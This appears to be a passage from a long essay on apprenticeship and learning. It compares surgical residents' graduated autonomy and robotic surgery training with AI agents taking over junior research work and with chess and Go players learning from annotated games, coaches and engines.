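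Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed 24,523 patients in 77 British hospitals. Patients of residents and of consultants were about equally likely to die within four months, though residents' patients had more of some complications, such as kidney injury (4.2% against 2.7%). Patients of unsupervised residents needed another operation less often than patients of supervised residents (1.7% against 3.3%). Consultants presumably supervised the harder cases, so this difference doesn't show that supervision makes residents perform worse.

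Residents are given independence mainly to make them better surgeons, but none of these studies followed them into practice to see whether it did. The benefit is still mostly an assumption, though a plausible one, since a resident who has never had to decide without help hasn't practised deciding. Chaochankit, Noonpradej and colleagues, in *The Critical Transition in Surgical Experience*, found that surgeons' complication rates were highest in their first year of independent practice and then improved. We would expect this if residents leave with something still to learn, but it can't show that more independence in residency would have taught it to them.

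### The dispute over lost autonomy

Liaw calls graduated autonomy the keystone of surgical training and thinks it has eroded. VA records support his view that it has declined. Based on Kashner and colleagues' figures, the attending was not scrubbed in for about 19% of residents' operations in 2005 and 11% in 2018, with an unexplained jump in 2016.

It is harder to establish that today's graduates are worse. Lazar and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 43% of fellowship programme directors suggested that new arrivals couldn't safely do half an hour of a basic operation on their own. In another survey, 90% of young surgeons said they had been ready for practice, while older surgeons thought that more than half of their younger colleagues had not been. Kahneman and Klein would give little weight to the young surgeons' confidence. But older members of every profession tend to think that training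 has become less rigorous, and neither survey compared graduates of 2013 with those of 1983.

There is only weak evidence that limits on working hours are to blame, although many surgeons think they are. Since 2003 American residents have been restricted to 80 hours a week, which might be expected to reduce the number of operations they do. But Lazar and colleagues describe a review by Ashraf and colleagues in which 11 studies found that the limits had no effect or a positive one on that number, and 7 found a negative one. (According to another review, the limits don't seem to have clearly helped patients.) Autonomy in VA hospitals also kept falling for 15 years after the limits came in. British trainees work under stricter European rules, yet do more than half of their final-year hernia repairs unsupervised.

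Shorter hours could still do damage that would not show up in a count of operations. Kumar and colleagues say that residents now spend less continuous time with the same mentor, which erodes the trust that used to let them operate alone. An attending who met a resident only the day before has little reason to stand back.

Other causes look at least as important. Lazar and colleagues cite a study in which second-year residents spent a median of 28.9 hours a week on electronic records, and those who spent more time on them tended to log fewer operations. American law and insurance rules also govern how much an attending can let a resident do alone. In a 2018 survey of one large programme, residents tended to blame pressure for efficiency and fear of lawsuits, while attendings tended to blame the residents' skills. Both groups agreed that limits on working hours were not the problem.

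Churchill and Halsted trained residents when patients had much less say in who operated on them and fewer ways to complain. Some of the autonomy that surgeons miss was probably unsafe. Restoring all of it would be a mistake without outcome data showing which parts were harmless, and the VA studies provide such data only for the kinds of case that attendings already hand over to residents.

### Entrustable professional activities

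The American Board of Surgery has responded by tying residents' independence more closely to demonstrated ability. An entrustable professional activity, or EPA, is a defined piece of clinical work that a supervisor can trust a resident to do with a stated amount of supervision. Kashner and colleagues list five levels: observing only, working under direct supervision, working under indirect supervision, practising independently, and supervising others. An activity can include more than the operation, such as deciding whether a patient with gallstones needs one.

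The board announced the project in February 2022, launched it in general surgery residencies in July 2023, and extended it to vascular surgery, children's surgery, complex cancer surgery and surgical critical care in August and September 2025. The project aims to certify residents for what they can do, whereas the older system mainly counted their years of training. Churchill had wanted something similar and in 1931 called a "frozen 5-year curriculum" unthinkable, although his own programme then gave every resident five years.

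There is little evidence yet about whether EPAs work. In January 2026 Lazar and colleagues wrote that EPAs still needed to be evaluated. The British paper on autonomy discusses an American centre that used them, where about 40% of attendings said that trainees could not repair a groin hernia independently at any stage of training. Fewer than 20% of the trainees said that attendings didn't trust them to do it. So attendings and trainees still disagreed about who was ready, even with the new ratings. *Key issues in surgical residency education*, from a committee that grew out of a 2022 summit on the reforms, calls for linking data on training with data on patients. Until someone does that for EPAs, they are a promising way to record attendings' opinions, and the mixed results for Milestones are a reason for caution.

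### What residency depends on

Several features of their work let surgeons hand over responsibility by degrees. First, they find out fairly soon how a patient did. Most of the studies above count deaths and complications within 30 days, and everyone agrees these are bad.

A resident can't learn much from his own totals, however. If he removes 50 gallbladders and each patient has a 5% risk of a complication, he should expect two or three complications. A resident whose patients have twice the risk should expect five, and chance could easily hide the difference. Residents get feedback within seconds, mostly from attendings, who gave about 200 instructions per operation in the recorded gallbladder removals. Pooled outcomes for thousands of patients, as in Michigan, show whether attendings can recognise good surgery, and they give residents some reason to believe their teachers.

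Standard operations make this possible. A resident who has removed 30 gallbladders has faced the same dangerous step 30 times, and his attending has faced it hundreds of times. Attendings can agree on what a good operation looks like, and researchers can match similar patients for comparison. There is less evidence for less standard work. The Zwisch scale applies only once the operation has begun, so it doesn't measure a surgeon's judgment about who needs surgery.

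Licensing keeps out people with too little training. In 1937 the American College of Surgeons inspected 270 hospitals' programmes, approved 89 outright and rejected half. Hospitals and patients now expect a surgeon to have finished an approved residency and passed the board's examinations. This expectation gives attendings a reason to teach and residents a reason to stay, but it sets only a minimum. Lazar and colleagues say surgical educators know very well that passing the board's examinations doesn't make someone ready to practise.

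Most importantly, the attending is a few feet away and can usually take over before a mistake becomes permanent. This lets the resident try dangerous steps on real patients at an acceptable risk, and it lets the attending trust him with a step slightly before she is sure he can do it. Residents also used to have plenty to do while training, because an attending operating through an open wound needed a second pair of hands. Robotic surgery later made that help much less necessary.

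## Robotic surgery, where trainees lost their part in the work

Most open operations need four hands, so the attending has to give a resident something useful to do. A surgeon using a robot can do nearly everything alone, so residents were still in the room but had much less to do. American surgeons did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, up 73% in five years, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

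Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent over two years watching trainees lose their part in robotic surgery and published his main study of it in 2019. The trainees' loss is a useful precedent for AI laboratories, where software agents have started to do work that a newcomer might once have learned from.

### What the second pair of hands was for

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident, Kristen, helping with an open prostate operation and a robotic one. In the open operation, she leads while the attending works beside her, with all four of their hands mostly in the patient. She closes the incision, letting a junior resident do the last stitches. In the robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet away and controls the da Vinci robot, which has four arms that hold instruments inside the patient. The attending knows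 that Kristen needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes, so she will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours, or about 6% of the time.

For the rest of a robotic operation, residents either stood by the patient, sucking out smoke and fluid, or watched from a second console. When they got the controls, attendings corrected them often, in front of everyone, and took the robot back at intervals. Beane calls this "helicopter" teaching. He reports in The Conversation that one resident complained to him about having nothing to do after losing control but think about the mistake, like a child in a "dunce cap". During an open operation, a resident who had just been corrected would carry on working.

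That resident had noticed a problem for graduated responsibility. The middle levels of the Zwisch scale, where teacher and learner share an operation, are easiest when both can operate at the same time. With the robot, one person or the other tended to have full control. A second console can in principle let two surgeons control the robot together, but according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane never saw them do it.

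### How few residents learned

In an article reprinted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), Beane reports watching 94 operations at five hospitals, for a total of 478 hours. He then interviewed people at 13 more top teaching hospitals, including senior surgeons and residents whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average.

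Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in traditional surgery. His thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, says that "only a very few" became confident and competent with the robot. InsideHook reports his guess, based partly on senior surgeons' opinions of their residents, that at most one in five succeeded at top hospitals. But all the residents could legally perform robotic surgery once they finished residency, including those who had mostly watched.

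The few who succeeded used methods that went against the norms of surgical training, usually out of sight. Beane calls this shadow learning.

Some residents specialised early, often starting in medical school, by looking for research projects and mentors that would get them near a robot. They neglected other subjects or their personal lives. Most were heading for jobs that needed general skills, and they were also likely to be badly prepared for a robotic operation that went wrong. A surgeon who nicks a vein may have to detach the robot quickly, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand, which is the kind of surgery these residents had skipped.

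Others rehearsed with videos and simulators. One resident watched an hour-long video perhaps 200 times. But surgeons often publish recordings of operations that went well, so he would have seen few mistakes and learned little about recovering from them. Some senior surgeons had the same complaint about simulators. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening, when the operating room was empty. Simulators did teach them to handle the controls, and this could impress an attending enough that he or she would let them operate on a patient. Some residents learned more actively by annotating recordings for each other, since they had to identify each phase, technique and type of failure.

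Many trainees learned by operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some worked for famous surgeons who were in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Urology residents, whose speciality had the most experience with robots, went to departments where the attendings knew less about robotic surgery. Those attendings trusted the residents because of where they had trained, and sometimes asked them for advice, but were less able to notice when a resident was operating badly. Working this way taught residents a lot, but it weakened the main protection for patients in an ordinary residency, which is an expert close enough to take over.

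Shadow learning also left struggling residents with less console time, because attendings gave more of it to residents who could already operate well. The successful residents had put in unusual effort to get practice, so they may have been unusually able or determined to begin with. The same methods might do less for an average resident.

### Second consoles and more practice

Giving the resident a second console is the obvious remedy, but there is little evidence that it improves learning. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, introduced a two-console version in 2009, well before Beane finished his fieldwork. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Crusco and colleagues in which 40 medical students tied knots on a simulator, half with one console and half with two. The two groups' speeds did not differ significantly.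 In another study in the review, 15 trainees who used two consoles were more satisfied because they could skip the phase of only assisting at the bedside, but the study had no single-console group. *Comparing Single and Dual Console Systems in the Robotic Surgical Training*, a survey of residents finishing in obstetrics and gynaecology, found that training was comparable with and without a second console, though few people replied.

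Residents in one Cincinnati programme did far more of the operating than Beane's findings suggest. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, used the robot's software to record who had the controls in 66 two-console operations during the first half of 2022. Residents had the controls for a median of 51–75% of the operating time, while their attendings coached them aloud. Nearly all the operations involved residents in their fourth or fifth year. Second- and third-year residents had the controls for 0–25% of the time.

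These shares may overstate how much of the surgery residents did. Residents reported cases voluntarily, so they may have left out some where they mostly watched, and a slow resident can spend half the time doing much less than half the operation. But the recordings also give a reason not to rely on residents' memories. Before the recording began, residents estimated they did only 0–25% of a typical robotic case, whereas senior residents' estimates straight after an operation were close to the recorded times. Beane's interviews could have the same weakness, although he also watched many operations himself.

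Both studies could be right. Yoder and colleagues studied a community programme where the most common operation was a hernia repair. Beane studied top hospitals and found that less prestigious ones, where there was less pressure to finish quickly, gave trainees more time at the controls. If both are right, the robot made it possible to exclude residents, but how much of the work they lost depended on whether attendings were willing to wait for them.

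Hospitals have been slow to agree on how to make room for residents. Yoder and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 68% of surgical programmes had a formal robotic curriculum. Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery*, still found no training pathway that surgeons had agreed on. Some programmes now set aside practice time. In July 2026, CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, described a session in which 16 residents practised on robots supplied by the manufacturer. One resident liked that it was "low stakes". With such sessions, residents don't have to wait for an empty operating room to practise, but they will still need attendings to let them operate on patients.

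### Agents that do an intern's work

An AI agent can carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A mentor might also start a newcomer on well-defined tasks.

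A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

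Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures are about tasks, so they don't show whether OpenAI has hired fewer junior researchers or whether the ones it has are learning less. The September report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That suggests researchers find agents very useful, but it doesn't show which colleagues they would give up.

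The September report contains a hint of how newcomers might lose contact with experienced people. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people turned to agents, and one team ended its office hours. This probably saved everyone involved time. But a newcomer who gets an agent to fix a script may never hear a colleague mention that the script miscounts apologies, or that the whole experiment is a bad idea.

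Research by Callen Anthony of New York University, which Beane describes, gives more direct evidence of juniors losing their part in the work. Anthony studied an investment bank where software helped to value companies. Junior analysts increasingly just pulled reports from the system and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. This was quicker and reduced the risk of mistakes, but the juniors no longer learned how to value a company. One group ignored the new arrangement and kept doing the analysis together. Their work was slower and contained some errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

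### Less practice, or earlier decisions

Junior researchers could lose their part in the work, as trainees in robotic surgery did. A mentor with a deadline can give a three-hour task to an agent or to a newcomer who will take all day and need help. Kristen's attending faced much the same choice, and he knew she needed the practice.

But a newcomer can use agents too, whereas a resident can't start an operation of her own. If agents cut the time per question from a month to a week, the researcher who noticed that her model had become less willing to admit mistakes could follow up about fifty such results a year instead of twelve. She would get more practice at choosing problems and learn much sooner which had been worth pursuing. According to the psychology of expertise, she needs both the practice and the quick feedback. A bad choice would waste some of her time and computing power, while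 a resident's mistake can injure a patient.

A learner would still have to make the choices herself. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that when exploring research directions, they often asked AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. A learner who asks AI what to investigate loses some of the practice in choosing that easier execution was supposed to give her.

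It is also unclear how long people will keep choosing research directions. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers still set priorities and that high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents produced. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment in November, but credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

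The hopeful and gloomy readings differ mainly on whether someone can learn to judge experiments without running many of them. Surgical residents lost practice at the skill they needed. A researcher who stops writing code loses practice at a different skill from choosing problems, so the loss could matter less. But Checkhov probably knew to distrust a low reading because he had spent so long adjusting threads and clamps himself. Agents still fail to finish more than half of two- to four-hour tasks unaided, and a newcomer who has never done such a task may not notice when the result is wrong.

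The hopeful reading seems more likely for a newcomer who has her own question, enough computing power, and a mentor who goes through the results with her. Someone hired mainly to carry out other people's plans is worse off, because agents can take over her work without anyone giving her decisions to make. The bank's partners could have used the time their software saved to teach their analysts, but most kept the interesting work for themselves.

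## Chess training through annotated games, coaches and computers

Chess players write down every move of their serious games, so a learner can practise on a master's decisions without the master being there. This practice takes no work away from anyone, and a bad choice does the learner no harm. Players trained this way from books long before computers could correct them. Even so, people often think of chess as a craft that a great coach passes on to a few gifted pupils.

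Reputation is easier to check in chess than in physics or surgery, because tournament players have an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. A novice has about 800, a player over 2,000 counts as an expert, and the world champion is not far below 2,900.

### One move from a world championship game

An annotated game is a record of the moves with written comments on why they were good or bad and what else the players could have done. To learn from one, a player covers the page partway through the game and decides what she would do next. She writes down her move, her reasons and the reply she expects, because once she has seen the answer she can easily persuade herself that she nearly chose it. Then she uncovers the master's move and the comment. If her choice was worse, she goes back through her reasons to find the mistake. She might have missed a threat, or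 calculated correctly but misjudged the resulting position.

The seventh game of the 1963 world championship match gives a good example. Mikhail Botvinnik, the champion, had the black pieces against Tigran Petrosian, and V. Akopian annotated the game for *Botvinnik – Petrosian* (Botvinnik, 2010). Petrosian has just moved his queen to a5 on move 23. (Letters name the columns, starting from White's left, and numbers name the rows, starting from White's side.)

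| | White (Petrosian) | Black (Botvinnik), to move |
|---|---|---|
| King | h2 | h8 |
| Queen | a5 | c8 |
| Rooks | c1, d1 | e7, f8 |
| Bishops | f3, f4 | f7, g7 |
| Pawns | a2, b3, c4, e2, f2, g3, h4 | a7, b7, c7, d6, f5, g6, h7 |

Suppose the learner decides to move the bishop from f7 to e8. She writes that it will go to c6 next and challenge White's strong bishop on f3. She uncovers the page and sees that the world champion played the same move. If she had only the list of moves, she would probably be satisfied with her answer.

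Akopian gives the move a question mark and calls it "completely incomprehensible". White's queen could take the undefended pawn on a7. If Black then carried out the learner's plan, the players would trade bishops on c6, and White's other bishop would take the pawn on d6. Black would be two pawns down with a rook under attack. Akopian thinks Black could avoid immediate disaster only by moving the queen to b8 to guard a7.

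Petrosian won differently, by pushing his pawn from c4 to c5 and, a move later, putting a bishop on d6, where it attacked one black rook with the other stuck behind it. Botvinnik had to give up a rook for a bishop, which was decisive in practice, though the game went on to move 52.

The learner can now see from her notes that she made a plan without asking what White's last move threatened. She can practise asking that question in every position she studies, whereas the advice "don't play bishop to e8" would help in only one.

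Akopian also remarks, at move 19, that Black has trouble defending the left side of the board now that his knight has left c6. From c6 the knight had guarded a7 and a5, so White's queen could not safely have gone to a5. Botvinnik had moved the knight at move 17, six moves before his blunder. A player who knows only that he lost has dozens of moves to suspect. A good annotator narrows them down, which partly makes up for the delay between a decision and its result.

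But Akopian couldn't know what Botvinnik was thinking, and he asks whether Black's next move was desperation or an oversight. Only Botvinnik could have answered that, and he believed that players should answer such questions about their own games in print.

### Publishing notes for others to refute

Botvinnik was world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963. Say Chess' *The Botvinnik Method For Chess Improvement* quotes his foreword to a collection of his games. He wrote that a player who wants to rise among the masters must learn to analyse and comment on games, because "that enables you to criticize your own failures and successes". He thought that notes made a few hours after a game didn't count as annotations and did the player harm, and that proper annotation took time and full concentration. He also advised players to publish their annotations so that other people could criticise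 them.

This was good advice, because a player going over his own loss is tempted to make excuses, such as that he was tired or that his plan was sound apart from one slip. A reader who disagrees can prove him wrong by giving the refuting moves. The reader doesn't need a reputation to do this, so an unknown amateur could in principle correct the world champion. Polanyi's apprentice has no such check, because he has to trust the master first.

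In *How To Analyze Your Own Games*, grandmaster Gserper describes how one of his students beat a grandmaster after nearly throwing the game away. The student had a large advantage with a knight on f6, right beside Black's king, but he moved the knight away and immediately lost the advantage. Gserper traced the mistake to a plan to bring the knight to d6, where it would look impressive but do less damage. The student had misjudged which square was better, and he could easily do so again in a game that looked quite different.

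Gserper recommends Botvinnik's method, except that players no longer have to publish their notes to get criticism. They can check their notes immediately with a chess engine (a program that analyses positions), though he still tells them to do their own analysis first.

Botvinnik's school for young players worked on the same principle. Garry Kasparov, a pupil who later became world champion, described it in a podcast that Say Chess quotes. The pupils met for seven to ten days at a time. Each presented four of his own games, at least one of which had to be a loss, and Botvinnik encouraged the others to comment, as readers did on his own games. The pupils also skied, played football and listened to him talk about past champions.

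Say Chess credits the school with producing the world champions Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, but this is weak evidence about its teaching. Karpov recalls in his foreword to the book on the 1963 match that he was "already quite a strong player" when he was a pupil there at twelve. The Soviet state promoted chess nationwide, so Botvinnik could choose from many talented children. As with the Nobel laureates' students, we would need to know what happened to equally strong children who didn't get in.

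Botvinnik also passed on his prejudices. When Kasparov analysed too quickly, Botvinnik warned him that he could become "another Larsen or Taimanov". This puzzled Kasparov, since both were among the best players in the world. He later realised that Botvinnik disapproved of Bent Larsen's unorthodox style and of Mark Taimanov's other career as a pianist. Kasparov could look up Larsen's results and judge for himself, but a pupil in a field without such results might mistake this kind of remark for good advice.

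### What coaches add to study

Most players never meet anyone like Botvinnik, so studies of ordinary tournament players are a better guide to what coaching does. *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues, 2005) surveyed two large groups of players about how much time they had spent on different chess activities. Serious solitary study predicted their ratings better than tournament play or lessons did. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of solitary study in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

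Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed the data for 377 of these players. They combined study time, tournament play and the number of chess books a player owned into one measure of serious activity, and private and group lessons into a measure of instruction. Among otherwise similar players, being one standard deviation higher in serious activity went with a peak rating about 165 points higher (a coefficient of 0.62). For instruction, the difference was about 50 points (a coefficient of 0.19).

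In 1994 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness suggested that study is probably more effective when a skilled teacher guides it. If so, an extra hour of study should go with a bigger rise in rating among players who had taken lessons than among those who hadn't. Burgoyne and colleagues also tested this and found no sign of it, for either private or group lessons.

Private lessons predicted peak ratings among players under 44, even after accounting for their study, tournaments, books and starting age, but not among players 44 and over. Older players may remember their lessons less accurately, or lessons may matter less as a player improves. The older group also had only 102 players, against 226 in the younger one, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The younger group included people in their early forties, so the result doesn't show that children in particular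 need a coach.

All these figures rely on people remembering how they spent their time over decades. A strong player who can't remember may assume he studied a lot. Talented players may also study more because they enjoy winning, in which case some of the apparent effect of study is an effect of talent.

Ambitious players and children with supportive parents probably get more lessons, and they might have done well anyway, which would make coaching look more effective than it is. But the analysis may also miss some of the benefit of coaching, because if a coach persuades a pupil to study for an extra hour a day, that hour is counted as study. The true effect of coaching could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.19 suggests. The data also don't distinguish good coaches from bad ones.

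Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021), in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, give the best evidence that good coaching makes study more productive. They asked 178 German-speaking players about their practice and how their ratings had changed over a year. The effect of practice was more than three times as large among players who reported a high level of good, individual training as among those who reported an average level. The players had to remember only one year, which is easier than remembering a whole career. But they rated their training by answering a single question, and someone whose rating had just gone up would naturally think well of their training. The question also covered help from clubs and chess partners, not only from coaches.

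In *The Role of Practice in Chess*, Campitelli and Gobet surveyed 104 players in Argentina, about 80% of whom had had a coach. Those who had tended to have higher ratings, but the link was no longer statistically significant when Campitelli and Gobet analysed players under and over 40 separately. Practice with other people, including tournament games, predicted ratings better than solitary practice did, the opposite of what Charness and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Campitelli and Gobet counted studying with other players as group practice, while Charness and colleagues counted only serious competition. Kasparov may have learned nearly as much from his fellow pupils as he would have from a second teacher.

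In both datasets, the number of chess books a player owned was one of the best predictors of rating. Strong players presumably buy more books because they are strong, so the books' effect on skill can't account for the whole correlation. Still, the correlation would be odd if players learned mainly from a coach's presence.

A more recent study, *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026), avoids the problem of memory by using time-stamped records of 44,213 players' activity on Chess.com. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Activities that resembled deliberate practice, meaning work designed to improve a particular skill, were associated with 3.61 times as much learning per hour as playing games. If this relationship is causal, someone who plays for nine hours and practises for one gets over a quarter of their improvement from the hour of practice.

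The link may not be entirely causal, since people who choose to practise probably care more about improving and may concentrate harder when they play. The activities also differed in how well they worked. But the result agrees with the older surveys that players can gain a lot from organised work on chess, and this work doesn't require a coach to be present.

### Chess computers in the West and the East

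Chess computers gave players an opponent that was always available. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union effectively couldn't until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to test whether the computers helped players improve. Because access depended mainly on where a player lived, the comparison largely avoids a problem with studying coaching, which is that players who hire coaches may already differ from those who don't.

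Gaessler and Piezunka compared the tournament results of Soviet and Western players from 1970 to 2000. Before 1977 there was no systematic difference in how the two groups were developing. Western players then gained on Soviet players, and the gap closed after 1989. Access to computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average, which made a player about 3% more likely to beat a former equal. This small gain is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

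The Soviet Union changed in many other ways around 1989, so the timing isn't conclusive. Two further results make the computers a more likely explanation. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited. The early machines were also better practice for a person playing White, and Western players seem to have improved more with White than with Black, though that difference could be due to chance.

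Players with few chess events nearby gained the most. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that computers replaced scarce human training partners. Strong players may not want to spend an evening playing someone much weaker, but a computer is available at any hour.

The computers were worse training partners than people in one respect, because players with access to them were less good at exploiting an opponent's blunders. A tired person sometimes makes a terrible move, but a machine plays consistently, so someone who practises against it gets less experience of noticing and punishing such mistakes. This is a mild form of Hogarth's wicked learning environment, because players trained against one kind of opponent and competed against another.

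These machines were mostly practice opponents. A player could lose to one without learning which move had been the mistake. Later engines could find the mistake and measure how much it had weakened the player's position, so they could correct even the best players in the world.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go players got a superhuman program to learn from quite suddenly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and there are far too many possible positions to calculate. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best professionals. The next year Leela, a program much stronger than any human, became available to everyone.

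Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. They used a program to calculate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points before the Go program Leela was released, and it fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%, afterwards. Players can't use a program during a professional match, so they must have improved beforehand.

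Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled players improved more than the best, although professionals at every level got better. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which is highest when the board is nearly empty. Memory could also be part of the reason, since professionals can memorise the openings the program plays most often.

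*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived. Memorizing the programs' moves is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because players developed new ideas of their own as well as adopting the programs' ideas.

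*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a move in one part of the board could affect the fighting elsewhere in professional games. Modern professionals leave more of these connected fights unresolved, which makes their games harder to play. The change was greatest from 2016 to 2019, but it began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but couldn't yet beat top professionals, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it. Professionals make mistakes more often as the fights accumulate through the middle of the game, while strong programs seem to make few errors throughout. Players seem to have learned to get into more complicated positions faster than they have learned to handle them.

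### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves the ideas behind a program's moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and Oxford, tried to find a chess program's ideas first and then teach them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes their work with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

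AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the continuation it preferred than along those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and found chess positions where it guided the choice of plan. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because the concepts did not seem new to human chess.

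Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines of play it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. This is much like studying an annotated game without written comments.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
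|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. A queen sacrifice four moves later works only because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the analysis. He had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and afterwards he solved two of four new ones.

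Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture them fully. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned from examples what no one had managed to put into words and no human master understood well enough to demonstrate. Polanyi thought this kind of learning required a master to imitate. But these learners were already among the best players in the world, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions.

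It isn't certain that the grandmasters learned the concepts. They may have improved because a dozen surprising answers led them to consider surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. It would have been better to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions and see whether they improved as much. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and the players did better on only 8 of the 13 concepts and worse on two.

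The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that, in the final test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one. They could now see the idea but didn't trust it enough to play it, so the scores may understate what they had learned. A few puzzles were evidently not enough to change the habits that had made them grandmasters.

### Asking for the answer too soon

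An engine can also prevent a player from learning. Stefanos Poulidis's *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week experiment that he and his co-authors ran with more than 200 students from chess clubs. All the students trained on the same app, which sometimes gave them tips automatically. One of the two groups compared could also ask for help that revealed the solution whenever they wanted.

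Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the students who could ask for help improved by 30%, while those who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that the students who could ask for help did better during training but much worse when they had to play without the AI. Their training results would therefore have misled both them and a coach. Covering the page before choosing a move protects a learner from the same temptation to rely on help.

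Players also tend to ask for feedback on the wrong games. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert used data on 52,000 people from an online chess platform and found that players were far more likely to ask the AI for feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. This supports Botvinnik's rule that every pupil had to bring a lost game.

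### What the answer key replaces

Learning chess depends less on a master's presence than the game's reputation suggests. A player needs to find out which of her decisions were wrong, and she can do that by checking her moves against an annotated game or an engine. Older annotators could be mistaken, but readers could test their claims move by move, and engines now do this in seconds. As a result, pupils increasingly don't need a coach to correct their moves.

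Masters still matter because they played the games and wrote most of the comments that learners study, but learners need access to that work more than time with the masters. Gaessler and Piezunka quote Kramnik's recollection of growing up in Russia without the strong computer opponents and large game collections that players have now. He had Botvinnik's school instead. A child who lives far from any strong player can now get, at home, much of the correction that such a player would give.

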